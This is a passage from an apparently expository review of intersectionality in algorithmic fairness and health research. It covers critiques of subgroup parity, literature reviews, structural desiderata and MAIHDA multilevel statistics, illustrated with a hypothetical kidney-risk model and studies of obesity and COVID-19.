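3. Equalizing a statistic changes only how an algorithm distributes something among groups.
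4. Full fairness also requires changing the structures that produce unfair distributions.
5. Parity is therefore fairness in a weak sense only.

Kong supports the second premise by tracing the errors reported in *Gender Shades* to their causes. The software did badly on darker-skinned women because the training images included few of them. The low-paid workers who gather such images may have unintentionally treated white men as typical people, and they risk losing their work if they depart from instructions. Engineering teams made up mostly of white men then failed to notice the omission. Part of this is conjecture, as Kong's wording indicates, but it shows how a group can be harmed without anyone intending it. Dividing the faces into finer groups would not change any of these conditions.

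An intersectional audit could still reveal the harm. Buolamwini and Gebru could sort faces by skin color without believing that skin color causes errors. The second premise shows only that such an audit doesn't explain a disparity, not that it measures the wrong thing.

For the third and fourth premises, Kong imagines a philosophy department that uses an algorithm for graduate admissions. Thirty white men and three Black women apply. If the algorithm admits a third of each group, ten white men and one Black woman get in, and the department stays much as it was. In a 2018 survey, 1.1% of people with philosophy doctorates in the United States were Black. Kong suggests that admitting two or all three of the women might be fairer.

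This example shows that equal rates can be unfair, but admitting two-thirds of one group and one-third of another is also a distribution, so the example supports a different target and does not yet take the argument beyond distribution. It also concerns selection rates, the measure that Kong mostly discusses, and does not fit the hospital well. Admitting one applicant leaves one less place for the others, whereas a better kidney model can find more of the Black women who need treatment without missing more of anyone else.

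American mortgage lenders rejected 18.4% of Black applicants and 8.8% of white applicants in 2017. Kong thinks more equal rates would be desirable, but they would leave in place both the inequality of wealth that began with slavery and a credit-scoring system that favors landlords. Some harms also involve nothing that could be distributed equally. Kong cites Safiya Noble's finding that a Google search for "black girls" returned mostly pornographic sites. A clinical language model that routinely described Black women as difficult patients would do similar harm, even if its diagnoses were equally accurate for every group.

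Errors can also have unequal consequences even when error rates are equal. Mirsch and colleagues take up Anna Lauren Hoffmann's argument that refusing a loan may inconvenience one applicant and devastate another. Similarly, one patient might lose an afternoon because of a false alarm from the kidney model, while another might lose her job.

Kong concludes that correcting an algorithm after the fact achieves weak fairness, whereas strong fairness means using algorithms to challenge oppression and make society fairer. Developers seeking strong fairness would ask whether a tool that predicts reoffending was meant to keep people in prison longer or to help them escape the poverty and addiction that lead to crime. They would ask whether the hospital meant to use the kidney model's flags to ration specialist appointments or to decide where to open new clinics. Kong does not expect computer scientists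 to end oppression alone, and wants them to work with other disciplines and the people an algorithm affects. Kong also argues that requiring parity between groups forces researchers either to keep subdividing them forever or to stop at an arbitrary point.

### What AI researchers do with the theory

Kong described the usual practice from a handful of well-known papers. A year later, Ovalle and colleagues checked a larger sample. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", collected 75 relevant papers and kept 30 that had appeared in AI venues. For each of Collins and Bilge's ideas they wrote three or four questions, such as whether a paper's authors mentioned power or discussed how their own social position had influenced the work. A paper counted as covering an idea if it answered at least one of that idea's questions, even implicitly.

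Three people rated 11 of the papers, and at least one person rated each of the other 19. On the 11 shared papers, all three raters agreed on 83% of the judgments. Their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Four of the papers were harder to classify, and the raters agreed unanimously on only four of the six ideas.

| Core idea | Papers covering it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
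| Complexity | 29 (97%) |
| Social inequality | 25 (83%) |
| Social justice | 25 (83%) |
| Relationality | 18 (60%) |
| Social context | 17 (57%) |
| Power | 16 (53%) |

The high figures are not very informative because the criteria were so easy to meet. For example, any paper that compared combined groups counted as covering complexity. The low figures are more informative, because a passing mention of power was enough to count and 14 papers didn't include one. Coverage of relationality appears even weaker on a stricter count, since only 7% of the papers answered three of the questions about it.

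Papers that cite scholarship on intersectionality seem to use more of the theory. Of the 22 that cited it, 14 covered power, compared with two of the eight that did not. Social context appeared in 73% of the papers that attributed bias to society, compared with 30% of those that attributed it only to data or models. These are associations in a small sample, and researchers who already care about power are presumably more likely to read Crenshaw.

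Ovalle and colleagues based their main conclusion on close reading rather than counts. They found that researchers "overwhelmingly reduce intersectionality to optimizing for fairness metrics over demographic subgroups", a habit that Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) also criticize in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*. One paper sought "intersectional fairness" by joining two columns of data, ethnicity and marital status. The paper that introduced differential fairness described interlocking systems of power only in its abstract. Several papers used American anti-discrimination rules to justify their targets while citing Crenshaw, who had shown how such law could make Black women invisible. The reviewers also criticized papers that shared their view. Kong's was among the 43% that did not state the social context of the work, which was often the United States.

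Judging by their titles, only two of the 30 papers were about health, one on predicting delirium and one on public health. Nobody has yet done an equivalent count for medicine. In September 2026, Dinh, St Louis and colleagues published a review plan, *Intersectionality in AI and Machine Learning for Health Care*, because it was still unclear how researchers in health AI understood intersectionality and applied it.

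### From a model's accuracy to patients' health

Lett and La Cava (2023), in *Translating Intersectionality to Fair Machine Learning in Health Sciences*, apply the structural view to clinical models. They object that fairness research has concentrated on model fitting and has reduced structural discrimination to a set of performance measures. They want developers to aim for more equitable health outcomes. According to a summary from La Cava's research group, *Translating Intersectionality to Fair Machine Learning* (Cava Lab, 2023), the six ideas also apply to collecting data, interpreting a model, moving it between sites and studying its effects after deployment.

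The kidney model shows why each stage matters, beginning with the definition of the task. The hospital trained the model to predict recorded kidney failure, so a woman with undiagnosed kidney failure counts as healthy. If 20 Black women were undiagnosed and the model flagged none of them, its true positive rate for Black women would be 50 out of 120, or 42%, rather than the 50% in the audit. Data collection can add to the problem if patients without insurance rarely come to the hospital.

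Suppose the model also relies on missed appointments. One doctor may see them as a sign that the patient is careless, while another may ask about bus routes and working hours. Missed appointments may also mean something different at a second hospital with an evening clinic, so the model could fail there for reasons unrelated to patients' kidneys.

Before updating the deployed model, the hospital has to find out who received treatment and whose kidneys survived, because successful treatment changes the data. If early treatment saves the kidneys of many flagged white men, the new records will list them as patients whose kidneys did not fail. A model retrained on those records would rate similar men as low risk, and might stop flagging those who need early treatment.

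Cava Lab's summary describes intersectionality as a way to make researchers face hard questions, such as how to be fair to a minority group when the sample is too small for certainty. It offers no formula for answering them, and states that intersectionality "is not a problem to be solved". It also cautions that some uses of machine learning may be inappropriate because the data cannot represent marginalized groups well enough or because nobody can deploy the tool fairly.

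### Ten desiderata, and the option of not deploying

Mirsch and colleagues tried to make the structural view more practical. They call the subgroup approach formal fairness, because it holds everyone to the same standard at the moment of decision. They contrast it with substantive fairness, which takes account of the inequalities behind the decision. They list ten desiderata for substantive fairness, which they describe as minimal requirements and not a checklist. The table shows what each might mean for the kidney model.

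| Desideratum | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| 1. Question the assumed neutrality of decisions | Ask whether doctors refer all patients for kidney tests equally readily |
| 2. State the developers' own social position | Record who chose the outcome and the cutoff, and what experience they lacked |
| 3. Use precise language and name oppression | Write "racism" where the evidence points to it, instead of "bias" |
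| 4. Question what social categories mean | Find out whether patients or clerks recorded race |
| 5. Do not rank forms of oppression | Keep disabled patients in the analysis even if the group is small |
| 6. Map structures of power and domination | Chart who controls referrals, budgets and clinic hours |
| 7. Recognize that small actions can have large effects, which differ by group | Check what a false alarm costs different patients |
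| 8. Align the system's purpose with its context and impact | Decide whether flags will ration care or extend it |
| 9. Consider privilege as well as disadvantage | Ask why some patients reach a specialist so early |
| 10. Recognize the chance to do more than criticize | Use the model to find where the hospital loses patients |

The first desideratum rests on the idea that people can suffer injustice as sources of knowledge. Mirsch and colleagues distinguish three forms, with examples from hiring. In medicine, a doctor might give too little credit to a woman's account of her pain. A patient might lack the words for what is happening to her, or she might describe it clearly but in terms that the hospital's forms have no place for. In each case the record understates her illness, and a model trained on the record repeats the error while appearing objective.

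Other recommendations are more concrete. Developers can publish statements of their own position alongside a model's documentation, let patients choose the categories that describe them, and give affected communities a veto over how a project uses their data. Mirsch and colleagues want both consent and refusal to count as legitimate outcomes, rather than simply asking for more data on neglected groups, since collecting it can expose people to surveillance.

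They also hold that "principled non-deployment" may sometimes be necessary. This is their sharpest difference from proponents of the subgroup view, who usually respond to a bad audit by trying to improve the model. But withholding a model leaves patients with whatever care they had before. If doctors working alone would find 60 of the 100 Black women whose kidneys will fail, and would find fewer once they relied on a model that finds 50, then the hospital should withhold it. If they would find only 30 alone, withholding it could harm the group it was meant to protect. Deciding whether to withhold a model therefore requires the kind of count that the subgroup view supplies.

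### Three projects measured against the theory

Turcios and colleagues turned the theory into five guidelines for machine-learning projects. A project should treat social identities as connected, account for inequality when collecting and balancing data, and respect history and culture. It should also avoid simplifying people for computational convenience, and be open about its methods and their ethical risks. The researchers listed 17 specific tests under these guidelines. They then reviewed 23 papers and chose three case studies from among those that cited Crenshaw, none of which was about health.

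*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) used American census data to study how developers should choose groups, train on small ones and evaluate the results. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on white women and Black men, among others, and tested them on Black women. Turcios and colleagues object that this contradicts the idea that race and gender shape each other. Their objection can partly be tested, because poor predictions for Black women would show that borrowing data from other groups had failed. Turcios and colleagues also object to a method that reassigned people listed under "Other" race to whichever group they most resembled in the data. They judged the project inconsistent with all five guidelines.

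The next case was a series of workshops in which participants used feminist theory to rethink the design of machine-learning systems. It did better, and it fully acknowledged the work's wider implications for society, which was the only one of the 17 tests that any project fully met. Even so, Turcios and colleagues found that the write-up discussed intersectionality only in its introduction and did not explain the role of social power.

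The third project analyzed word use in narratives from the nineteenth-century American South and found that the texts gave Black men more authority than they gave white women. Turcios and colleagues think this contradicts what Black men lived through. The reviewers ask whether the analysis had adopted a white colonial perspective, since many enslaved people could not read or write. Their criticism could also apply to hospitals' medical notes, which one group of people writes about another.

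Some of the tests could not separate a good clinical model from a bad one. For example, every risk score would fail the test that researchers avoid rigidly fitting individuals into mathematical equations. Turcios and colleagues describe the framework as preliminary.

### How the subgroup view can answer

The critics all leave room for subgroup measurement. Kong calls it "a step forward", but in the same paper calls equal error rates a "band-aid solution". Ovalle and colleagues write that they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright", and Mirsch and colleagues say that social categories remain essential for finding disparities. Lett and La Cava helped develop proportional multicalibration, one of the subgroup view's own measures, in the same year they published their critique. On the subgroup side, Wang and colleagues describe their technical steps as necessary but not sufficient, and Islam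 and colleagues conclude that computer scientists need to work closely with the humanities and social sciences. The two camps disagree mostly about what should happen besides measurement, and about whether measurement alone should be called intersectionality.

A more serious reply is that developers can't be held to a demand nobody can check. A hospital board can require a gap between groups of less than five points and ask for the figures, but it would struggle to establish whether a supplier had mapped structures of domination well enough. Reviewers who take the structural view disagree about whether the same paper meets their standard. Ovalle and colleagues praise Wang and colleagues' paper as an example of statistics that preserve the distinct social and historical character of groups, while Turcios and colleagues found that it compromised people's identities and failed every guideline.

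Some structural demands, however, are specific enough to check. A board can check whether patients had a veto, whether the supplier named the people who chose the outcome, and whether anyone studied the model's effects after deployment. It can also count how many Black women received early treatment, which was 32 in 100 at the hospital. This figure is as easy to audit as a true positive rate if the hospital keeps the records.

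Measures that are easy to check can also encourage the wrong behavior. Mirsch and colleagues cite Johannes Himmelreich and co-authors' argument that some fairness measures discourage developers from collecting data on neglected groups. The definition of Kearns and colleagues has this weakness because it weights unfairness to a group by the group's size. A supplier whose model worked poorly for Black women would therefore have a reason to recruit fewer of them as test patients.

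Finally, an audit can be the first step of a structural inquiry. Nobody at the hospital would have asked why Black women's kidney failure went unnoticed if somebody hadn't counted the missed cases. The schizophrenia tutorial by Wang, Maslej and Sikstrom similarly starts with a model's errors and moves on to the diagnostic tools, clinical encounters and health policies that produced its data. Whether a real audit gets that far depends on who reads it. A data scientist can retrain the model but usually has no authority over the clinic's opening hours.

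## The view from health research: mapping inequality across a population

The population view uses intersectionality to map inequalities in who is ill and who goes untreated across combinations of race, sex, income and other characteristics. It is the view of social epidemiologists, who study how social conditions affect the spread of illness through a population. The subgroup and structural views both begin with a model, but social epidemiologists usually have no model to audit.

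Health researchers would first study kidney failure in everyone who lives near the hospital, then ask how well the model detects it. Their map might show that the disease is most common among poor Black women, many of whom have never seen a specialist. The hospital would then know where missed cases would do the most harm. Researchers also map access to care. *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers* examines who lacks a regular provider, and *A Multilevel Analysis of HIV Care Outcomes Across Age, Race, and Housing* examines the treatment of American women veterans.

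### Describing inequality and explaining it

*Intersectionality in quantitative research* (Bauer, Churchill and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two uses of the theory. Descriptive intersectionality estimates an outcome for each intersectional group and compares the estimates. Analytic intersectionality investigates the causes of the differences. A descriptive study of the hospital's district might report that kidney failure affects 4% of Black women and 2% of white men. An analytic study might estimate how much of that difference would disappear if doctors treated high blood pressure equally early in both groups.

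Descriptive and analytic studies need different statistics. If Black women in the district are poorer than white men, a descriptive study should not adjust for that difference, because their poverty is part of the inequality it describes. An analytic study has to adjust for anything that could distort its estimate of a cause's effect, and it usually needs records that follow people over time.

The sociologist Leslie McCall divides research on intersectionality by how it treats categories such as race and sex. Intercategorical research uses them provisionally to compare groups, as the hospital's confusion tables do. Intracategorical research studies people in one position closely, such as single mothers on income assistance, and questions how well the category describes them. Anticategorical research rejects fixed categories because they help reproduce inequality. Bauer and colleagues doubt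 that statistics can be used for anticategorical research at all, since nearly every statistical method starts by sorting people into categories. They also tried to classify published studies under McCall's headings but gave up because their reviewers agreed too rarely.

### Additive and multiplicative interaction

Crenshaw's "greater than the sum" claim resembles what epidemiologists call interaction, where two factors together have a different effect from what one would predict from their separate effects. Whether an interaction exists depends on how one makes that prediction.

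Suppose an illness affects 10% of well-off white people, 20% of poor white people, 30% of well-off Black people and 50% of poor Black people.

| Way of combining the separate effects | Predicted rate | Observed rate of 50% is |
|---|---|---|
| Add the extra risks: 10 + 10 + 20 | 40% | higher |
| Multiply the risk ratios: 10 × 2 × 3 | 60% | lower |
| Multiply the odds ratios | 49% | almost the same |

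The last row uses odds, the chance of being ill divided by the chance of not being ill. The odds are 0.11 for well-off white people, 0.25 for poor white people and 0.43 for well-off Black people, so the predicted odds are 0.25 × 0.43 / 0.11, or 0.96. Logistic regression, the most common model in this field, works with odds. A researcher who used it here would report almost no interaction, while a colleague who added risks would report a large one.

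Bauer and colleagues consider the additive scale more useful for public health and for studying causes. On that scale, there are 100 more cases per 1,000 poor Black people than expected from adding the separate effects of race and poverty, and a health service has to treat all of those extra cases. Few researchers report additive interaction when it isn't part of their software's output. Of 123 papers that included interaction terms in multiplicative models, only nine took the extra steps to calculate it.

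An interaction term can also mix up different processes. In *Untangling Synergistic Effects of Intersecting Social Identities with Partial Information Decomposition*, Varley and Kaminski (2022) separate synergy, the information about an outcome that only race and sex together provide, from redundancy, the information that either one provides. Hostility aimed specifically at Black women would produce synergy, while a penalty for belonging to any minority would produce redundancy. In artificial data, the usual interaction term could not distinguish the two. Using their method, they found a large synergy between race and sex in American incomes, although information theorists have not agreed on a formula for dividing information this way.

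*Health experiences and inequalities across intersecting social identities in health research* (Alexander-Sefre, Sherratt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies and found that people who belonged to several under-served groups at once tended to be less healthy, with many exceptions. In one study, high blood pressure was more common at higher incomes among men, especially Black men, but less common at higher incomes among Black and South Asian women. Such exceptions are compatible with intersectionality, which does not predict that people with the most disadvantages will always have the worst health. The reviewers mostly collected researchers' own interpretations and did not grade the studies' quality, so the general tendency is less certain than the fact that there are exceptions.

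### How MAIHDA works

Combining many characteristics produces hundreds of groups, and ordinary regression works poorly with that many. In 2015 the sociologist Clare Evans proposed an alternative, now called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). It is based on a technique that education researchers use to study pupils within schools, and treats each intersectional group, or stratum, as if it were a school. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) explain the procedure in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*.

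1. Sort people into strata. The tutorial uses two sexes, three racial or ethnic groups, and four levels each of education, income and age, which makes 384 strata.
2. Fit a model that contains only an overall average and a random effect for each stratum. A random effect is the stratum's departure from the average. The model assumes that these departures follow a bell curve, and estimates its variance.
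3. Calculate the share of all variation that lies between strata. The rest lies between people in the same stratum.
4. Add main effects, which are adjustments for each characteristic separately. The adjustment for being a woman, for example, is the same in every stratum. Any variation that still remains between strata is interaction.
5. Estimate the outcome for each stratum by combining the main effects with the stratum's own random effect.

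Ordinary regression would need 384 coefficients to let every stratum differ freely. The model in step 4 has 13, plus one number for the variance of the random effects.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as kidney failure, the calculation uses the logit scale, which is the logarithm of the odds. Researchers cannot estimate the variance within strata directly on this scale, so they usually set it at 3.29, the variance of a standard logistic distribution. If the stratum variance in the hospital's district is 0.20, the share of variance between strata is 0.20 / (0.20 + 3.29), or 5.7%. If adding main effects cuts the stratum variance to 0.02, the share falls to 0.6%. Main effects then account for 90% of the inequality between strata, and interaction accounts for the other 10%.

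Even a share as small as 5.7% can accompany large differences in risk. If a typical stratum has a 20% risk, a variance of 0.20 means about two-thirds of strata have risks between 14% and 28%.

Small strata give unreliable averages, so the model pulls them toward its prediction. When the outcome is a measurement, the weight on a stratum's own average is

stratum variance / (stratum variance + variance within strata / number of people in the stratum).

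The tutorial uses simulated data on HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, with an overall average of 40.8. The variance is 9.33 between strata and 90.26 within them. The model therefore gives a stratum's observed average a weight of 0.91 if the stratum has 100 people and 0.51 if it has 10. If both strata had an observed average of 50, the model would estimate 49.2 for the large one and 45.5 for the small one.

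With main effects in the model, each stratum's estimate moves toward the prediction for its own combination of characteristics. Evans and colleagues prefer this because that prediction is probably closer to the truth than the overall average. But the stratum variance is now only 0.80, so the weights fall to 0.47 for 100 people and 0.08 for 10. The model discards more than half of the apparent interaction even in a stratum of 100, and 72% of the strata in the tutorial are smaller than that. Discarding this much prevents many false alarms, but it also means that finding no interaction in a small stratum is weak evidence that there is none.

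### Obesity in Britain and COVID-19 in Sweden

*Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity* (Hutchinson, Darko and colleagues, 2026) applied MAIHDA to 452,339 volunteers in UK Biobank, a medical research database. It grouped them into 320 strata by household income, neighbourhood deprivation, sex, ethnicity and age. Differences between strata accounted for 6.5% of the variation in body mass index (BMI), and 26.5% of that share was due to interaction between these characteristics.

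Including interactions changed the predicted BMI gaps for particular groups. Among women under 55 with high incomes in affluent neighbourhoods, main effects alone predicted a gap of 1.48 points between Black and white women, while the full model predicted 2.21. For men of the same age group, income and neighbourhood type, the gap fell from 1.49 to 0.40. A single adjustment for ethnicity would have understated the difference among women and overstated it among men. Across all strata, the range of predicted BMI widened from 4.9 to 6.7 points. However, the sample was 95% white, and three of the strata of Black men had fewer than ten members.

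When the researchers repeated the analysis with fat mass, the share of variation between strata rose to 25.2%, of which only 3.5% was interaction. They conclude that fat mass reveals more inequality. But women naturally carry more fat than men, and by the study's coefficients, this difference accounts for roughly four-fifths of the variation between strata. A large share of variation between strata therefore does not necessarily indicate injustice.

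*Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 hospitalisation and mortality* (Löve, Priebe and colleagues, 2026) covers every adult in Sweden through four waves of the pandemic, from March 2020 to March 2022. The country recorded 67,997 hospitalisations and 15,895 deaths. The researchers analysed people under 70 separately from those aged 70 or over, and divided each age group into 40 strata by sex, income, education and the income level of the country of birth.

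Among people under 70, differences between strata made up 25% of the variation in deaths in the first wave and 15% to 22% in later waves. For hospitalisation, the share ranged from 7% to 14% across the two age groups. These shares describe an underlying tendency on the logit scale. They do not mean that anyone could have predicted a quarter of the deaths, because fewer than 3 in 10,000 people under 70 died and almost everyone in every stratum survived.

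Single-axis results showed that men, migrants from poorer countries and people with little education faced higher risks, but comparing strata revealed large differences within these groups. Among men of 70 or more who were born in low-income countries, the death rate in the first wave was almost four times as high for those with low income and education as for those with high income and education. In the first two waves, the ten strata under 70 with the most hospitalisations all consisted of migrant men, but by the fourth wave five of the top ten consisted of migrant women.

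Some of the changes in death rates may be due to chance. Only 156 people under 70 from low-income countries died, an average of about five for each stratum in each wave.

Most of the inequality in Sweden was additive. One exception was younger men from low-income countries who had high education but low income. Among them, the usual protective association with education reversed. Löve and colleagues suggest that many of these men worked in jobs that were below their qualifications and exposed them to the virus, but they did not test this explanation with the registers used to form the strata.

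### How much of the theory survives in the statistics

Health researchers who adopt these methods do not necessarily adopt the theory behind them. Bauer and colleagues reviewed 707 quantitative papers on intersectionality published up to May 2020 in psychology, sociology, medicine and other fields. About 41% of the applied papers studied a health outcome. The table gives figures for the 681 papers that analysed data.

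| Characteristic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not define or explain intersectionality | 26.9% |
| Cited none of Crenshaw, Collins or the Combahee River Collective | 32.0% |
| Cited none of 45 papers on intersectional methods | 47.0% |
| Used some categories with no clear link to social power | 17.5% |
| Used regression with main effects only | 17.3% |

The last row shows the most serious statistical problem, because a model with only main effects assumes that disadvantages add up in the same way for everyone. Even among the 617 papers with clear intersectional groups to compare, only 57.7% reported results for every group. Readers of the other papers could not check the results for any group that the researchers left out.

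A paper could pass most of these tests with a definition and a citation, and Bauer and colleagues found the definitions too hard to grade for quality. Only ten papers used MAIHDA, so the review provides more evidence about ordinary regression than about the newer method. The reviewers proposed reporting guidelines, and the Public Health Agency of Canada has since issued a checklist.

### Are the differences too small, or too simple?

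Critics can point out that knowing someone's stratum usually reveals little about that person's health. In *Mental Health and the Intersection of Perceived Discrimination and Social Inequalities*, strata accounted for 7.0% of the variation in depressive symptoms among students in Germany and 6.1% of the variation in exhaustion. Social epidemiologists commonly grade 5% to 10% as moderate. Much of a larger share can come from one characteristic. In the study of primary care providers, 23.2% of the variation was between strata, but age alone explained almost half of that and gender explained 5%.

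Evans and colleagues reply that strata can account for a small share of the variation and still differ widely in their averages. In an earlier study of births, strata accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in weight among single babies, because birth weight varies for many reasons. Yet the average weights in the highest and lowest strata differed by 388 grams, enough to matter clinically. They also think a low share is useful for health services to know about, because it shows that many ill people belong to strata with low average risk. A programme for "high-risk groups" alone would miss these people and might stigmatize those it targeted. Evans and colleagues favour help for everyone, with more for those who need it most.

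Dividing a population into more strata does not necessarily increase the share of variation that lies between them. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, tested this with a survey of more than 42,000 people about gender-based violence in European research organisations and found no significant relationship between the number of strata and that share.

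Evans and colleagues argue that intersectionality has not failed just because most inequality is additive, as in Sweden. A statistical interaction shows only how people's experiences under racism, sexism and other systems affect one outcome, in one sample, at one time. A Black woman may face discrimination specific to Black women even if her blood pressure is no higher than the sum of the main effects of race and gender would predict. Evans and colleagues therefore call intersectionality a framework for analysis rather than a testable theory.

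But if additive results cannot count against intersectionality, then interactions such as those in UK Biobank cannot count as proof of it either. Researchers can still test narrower claims, for example that an adjustment for ethnicity should differ between women and men. These claims are the ones that matter to someone planning a service.

Statisticians also dispute the method itself. In *Math versus meaning in MAIHDA*, Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) questioned whether users interpret its random effects correctly. *Multilevel versus Single-Level Regression for the Analysis of Multilevel Information* defended them. Wilkes and Karimi later argued for keeping ordinary regression with interaction terms, and Evans, Borrell and Bell (2024) replied in *Clarifications on the intersectional MAIHDA approach*. The choice matters less when data are plentiful. In *Comparing the efficacy of fixed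 effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024), Lizotte's group found both methods highly accurate with 100,000 people and 3,125 in each stratum. With less data, MAIHDA's conservative estimates help, but in the simulations of *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, some interactions still looked significant when they should not have.

### What a map leaves unexplained

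Löve and colleagues acknowledge that MAIHDA measures inequality within and between strata but cannot explain what causes it, and Hutchinson and colleagues describe their results as a descriptive exploration. People who hold the structural view may find this a serious failing. A table that shows Black women with the highest BMI includes nothing about racism, and a careless reader could attribute the result to biology. Bauer and colleagues report a similar concern among scholars, that documenting inequalities in ever finer detail can make groups seem inherently different without suggesting what to do.

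Evans and colleagues share the concern. They want researchers to state which social processes they think are responsible, because leaving the cause open may encourage biological explanations. Naming racism in the discussion helps prevent that misreading, but it does not show that racism caused the result. Showing that requires analytic methods such as intersectional mediation analysis, which Bauer and colleagues describe. It estimates how much of the inequality between groups is accounted for by something changeable, such as late treatment, and allows the effect of that factor to differ between groups. Such analyses need good data on the suspected cause, but 81.6% of the papers in Bauer and colleagues' review used data from a single point in time.

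A map can still help a hospital decide where to look. The finding about educated Swedish migrants on low incomes points to working conditions, which researchers could study using occupational data or interviews.

### From mapping illness to auditing a model

The hospital could use MAIHDA to audit the model by changing the outcome from illness to error. It would take the patients whose kidneys failed, record whether the model had flagged each one, and sort them into strata. The share of variation between strata would show how far missed cases depended on patients' social positions.

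Adding main effects would then show roughly how much of the problem single-axis audits could detect. The hospital's retrained model passed every single-axis audit, so main effects for race and sex would explain none of the 40-point gap, which would remain entirely as interaction. The method would be useful only if the hospital added characteristics such as age, income and disability, because four strata are too few to estimate a variance reliably.

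Evans and colleagues list applications ranging from depression and HPV vaccination to schooling and environmental hazards, but none is an audit of a model's errors. Machine-learning researchers have used other statistical methods to address the same problem of small groups. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019), from QuantumBlack, a McKinsey company, extends single-attribute fairness measures to intersectional groups and proposes ways to estimate them robustly when some groups have little data.

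MAIHDA pulls estimates for small strata toward the values predicted by main effects, and an auditor would need to treat this adjustment differently than an epidemiologist would. Suppose main effects predict that a hospital's model will miss 30% of cases in some stratum, and it misses 8 of 10. With a stratum variance of 0.20, MAIHDA would estimate the miss rate at about 46%. That is a reasonable guess about future patients if the stratum resembles the others. But the model may have a fault that affects only this group, and the hospital could conclude from the 46% estimate that the problem is moderate. The auditor should report the 8 missed cases out of 10 alongside the estimate.

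## Which groups to compare, and who decides

An intersectional audit starts with a list of groups, and the three views differ on how to choose them. Under the subgroup view, the hospital would list the combinations of protected attributes that its data can support. Social epidemiologists would choose characteristics that mark a person's position in society, such as income and ethnicity. People who hold the structural view would first ask which systems of power affect kidney patients, and who gets to write the list.

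### Kong's dilemma

Kong argues that the subgroup view has no good way to complete its list of groups. In an invented example, a company trains a hiring algorithm on 25 years of its own records. The algorithm learns to favor white men over Asian women, whom the company hardly ever promoted. The company could respond by requiring equal hiring rates across combinations of race and gender. But if Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees had usually done well there, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees had not, the algorithm would learn that pattern too. The company would then have to decide whether to protect the second group of men as well or treat their poor record as a coincidence.

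If the company tries to protect every possible group, it has to keep splitting groups into smaller ones. Thirty yes-or-no attributes already make more than a billion groups, and eventually each applicant is a group of one. If the company stops earlier, it leaves some groups out, and Kong thinks critics can call any stopping point arbitrary. The algorithm would then be fair only to the groups somebody happened to pick, which is the same fault that Kearns and colleagues named gerrymandering.

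Kong rejects two rules for limiting which groups to compare. The first protects only the groups that the law protects, but the law can lag behind. Legal protection for sexual orientation and gender identity, for example, is fairly new. The second protects only groups that are large enough to analyse, but a group may be small in the data because of the oppression that the audit should detect. At the hospital, there might be too few uninsured Black women to analyse because most cannot afford to come.

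### Whether the splitting has to go on

Endless splitting is a problem only if fairness requires equal results for every conceivable group. Kong acknowledges that the definitions by Kearns and colleagues and by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do not require this, so the argument against them depends on the charge that their choice of groups is arbitrary.

In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, the philosophers Gasdaglis and Madva trace the endless splitting to one reading of the theory. If intersectionality is a general claim about what social groups are, "Black women" is no more basic a group than "Black people", because poor and rich Black women also have different experiences, and each of those groups can be split again. They suggest treating it instead as a regulative ideal, Kant's term for a principle that guides an inquiry without asserting what the inquiry will find. Researchers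 should assume that any two social categories may shape each other, and look for such connections to expose and oppose injustice. They would then need evidence to establish whether two categories do interact in a given case. On this reading, the hospital could audit race, sex and age this year and add disability next year, without claiming that either list was complete.

Wang and colleagues gathered such evidence by testing how well different models made predictions for Black women. They trained each model on the same number of people, all from one group, and scored its predictions on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For predicting income, a model trained on white men scored 76, and one trained on Black women scored 75. For predicting whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes, the scores were 59 and 67. Training on data from Black women therefore improved predictions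 about commutes but made no clear difference to predictions about income.

The finest categories are not always best for training. Wang and colleagues sorted Asian and Pacific Islander people into one group, two groups or more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. They trained several algorithms on each version and measured the gap across the small groups. Training on the small groups did not always produce the smallest gap, perhaps because models overfit when groups are small. They recommend using both background knowledge and experiments to choose training categories, but evaluating the finished model on the finest groups available.

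A choice of groups is not necessarily arbitrary just because people can dispute it. If the hospital audits Black women because earlier research found that doctors diagnosed their kidney disease late, critics can examine that research. Kong's example also depends on such a distinction, since discrimination held back the Asian women, while the men's record may be a coincidence. Kong does show that statistics alone cannot settle the choice, so somebody has to make it and defend it.

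### The groups that health researchers choose

Most health researchers choose familiar categories to compare. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 healthcare AI papers from 2020 to 2024 that assessed fairness between groups.

| Kind of characteristic | Papers using it | Most common examples |
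|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 66 (90%) | Sex (67%), race or ethnicity (64%), age (36%) |
| Socioeconomic | 14 (19%) | Insurance (8%), income (7%), education (7%) |
| Clinical | 10 (14%) | Disease status (4%) |
| Institutional | 4 (5%) | Hospital location (3%) |

Some papers appear in more than one row. None of the 73 papers used disability, although many legal systems protect it, and none used limited English. Mahamadou and colleagues suspect that researchers use whatever the available datasets contain. Their search covered one database and required the phrase "bias mitigation", so it may have missed papers that measured unfairness without trying to correct it. They also counted each characteristic separately, so their figures do not show how many papers combined two or more.

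*Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity* (Norz, Beeck and Ammenwerth, November 2026) reviews 22 publications on bias and patient empowerment. Patient empowerment broadly means patients' ability to understand their care and take part in decisions about it. Many of the publications concerned chatbots and other tools that patients use themselves. Seven of the 22 considered two or more dimensions of disadvantage.

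Even seven is a generous count, because publications could qualify without analysing the dimensions jointly. Three dealt with older people who had weak digital skills, and two with disability and access. Another discussed the risks of disease surveillance for ethnic and sexual minorities but measured nothing about them. Only one, a study of neurological intensive care, examined race together with language and neighbourhood poverty.

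### Choosing by oppression or by clinical harm

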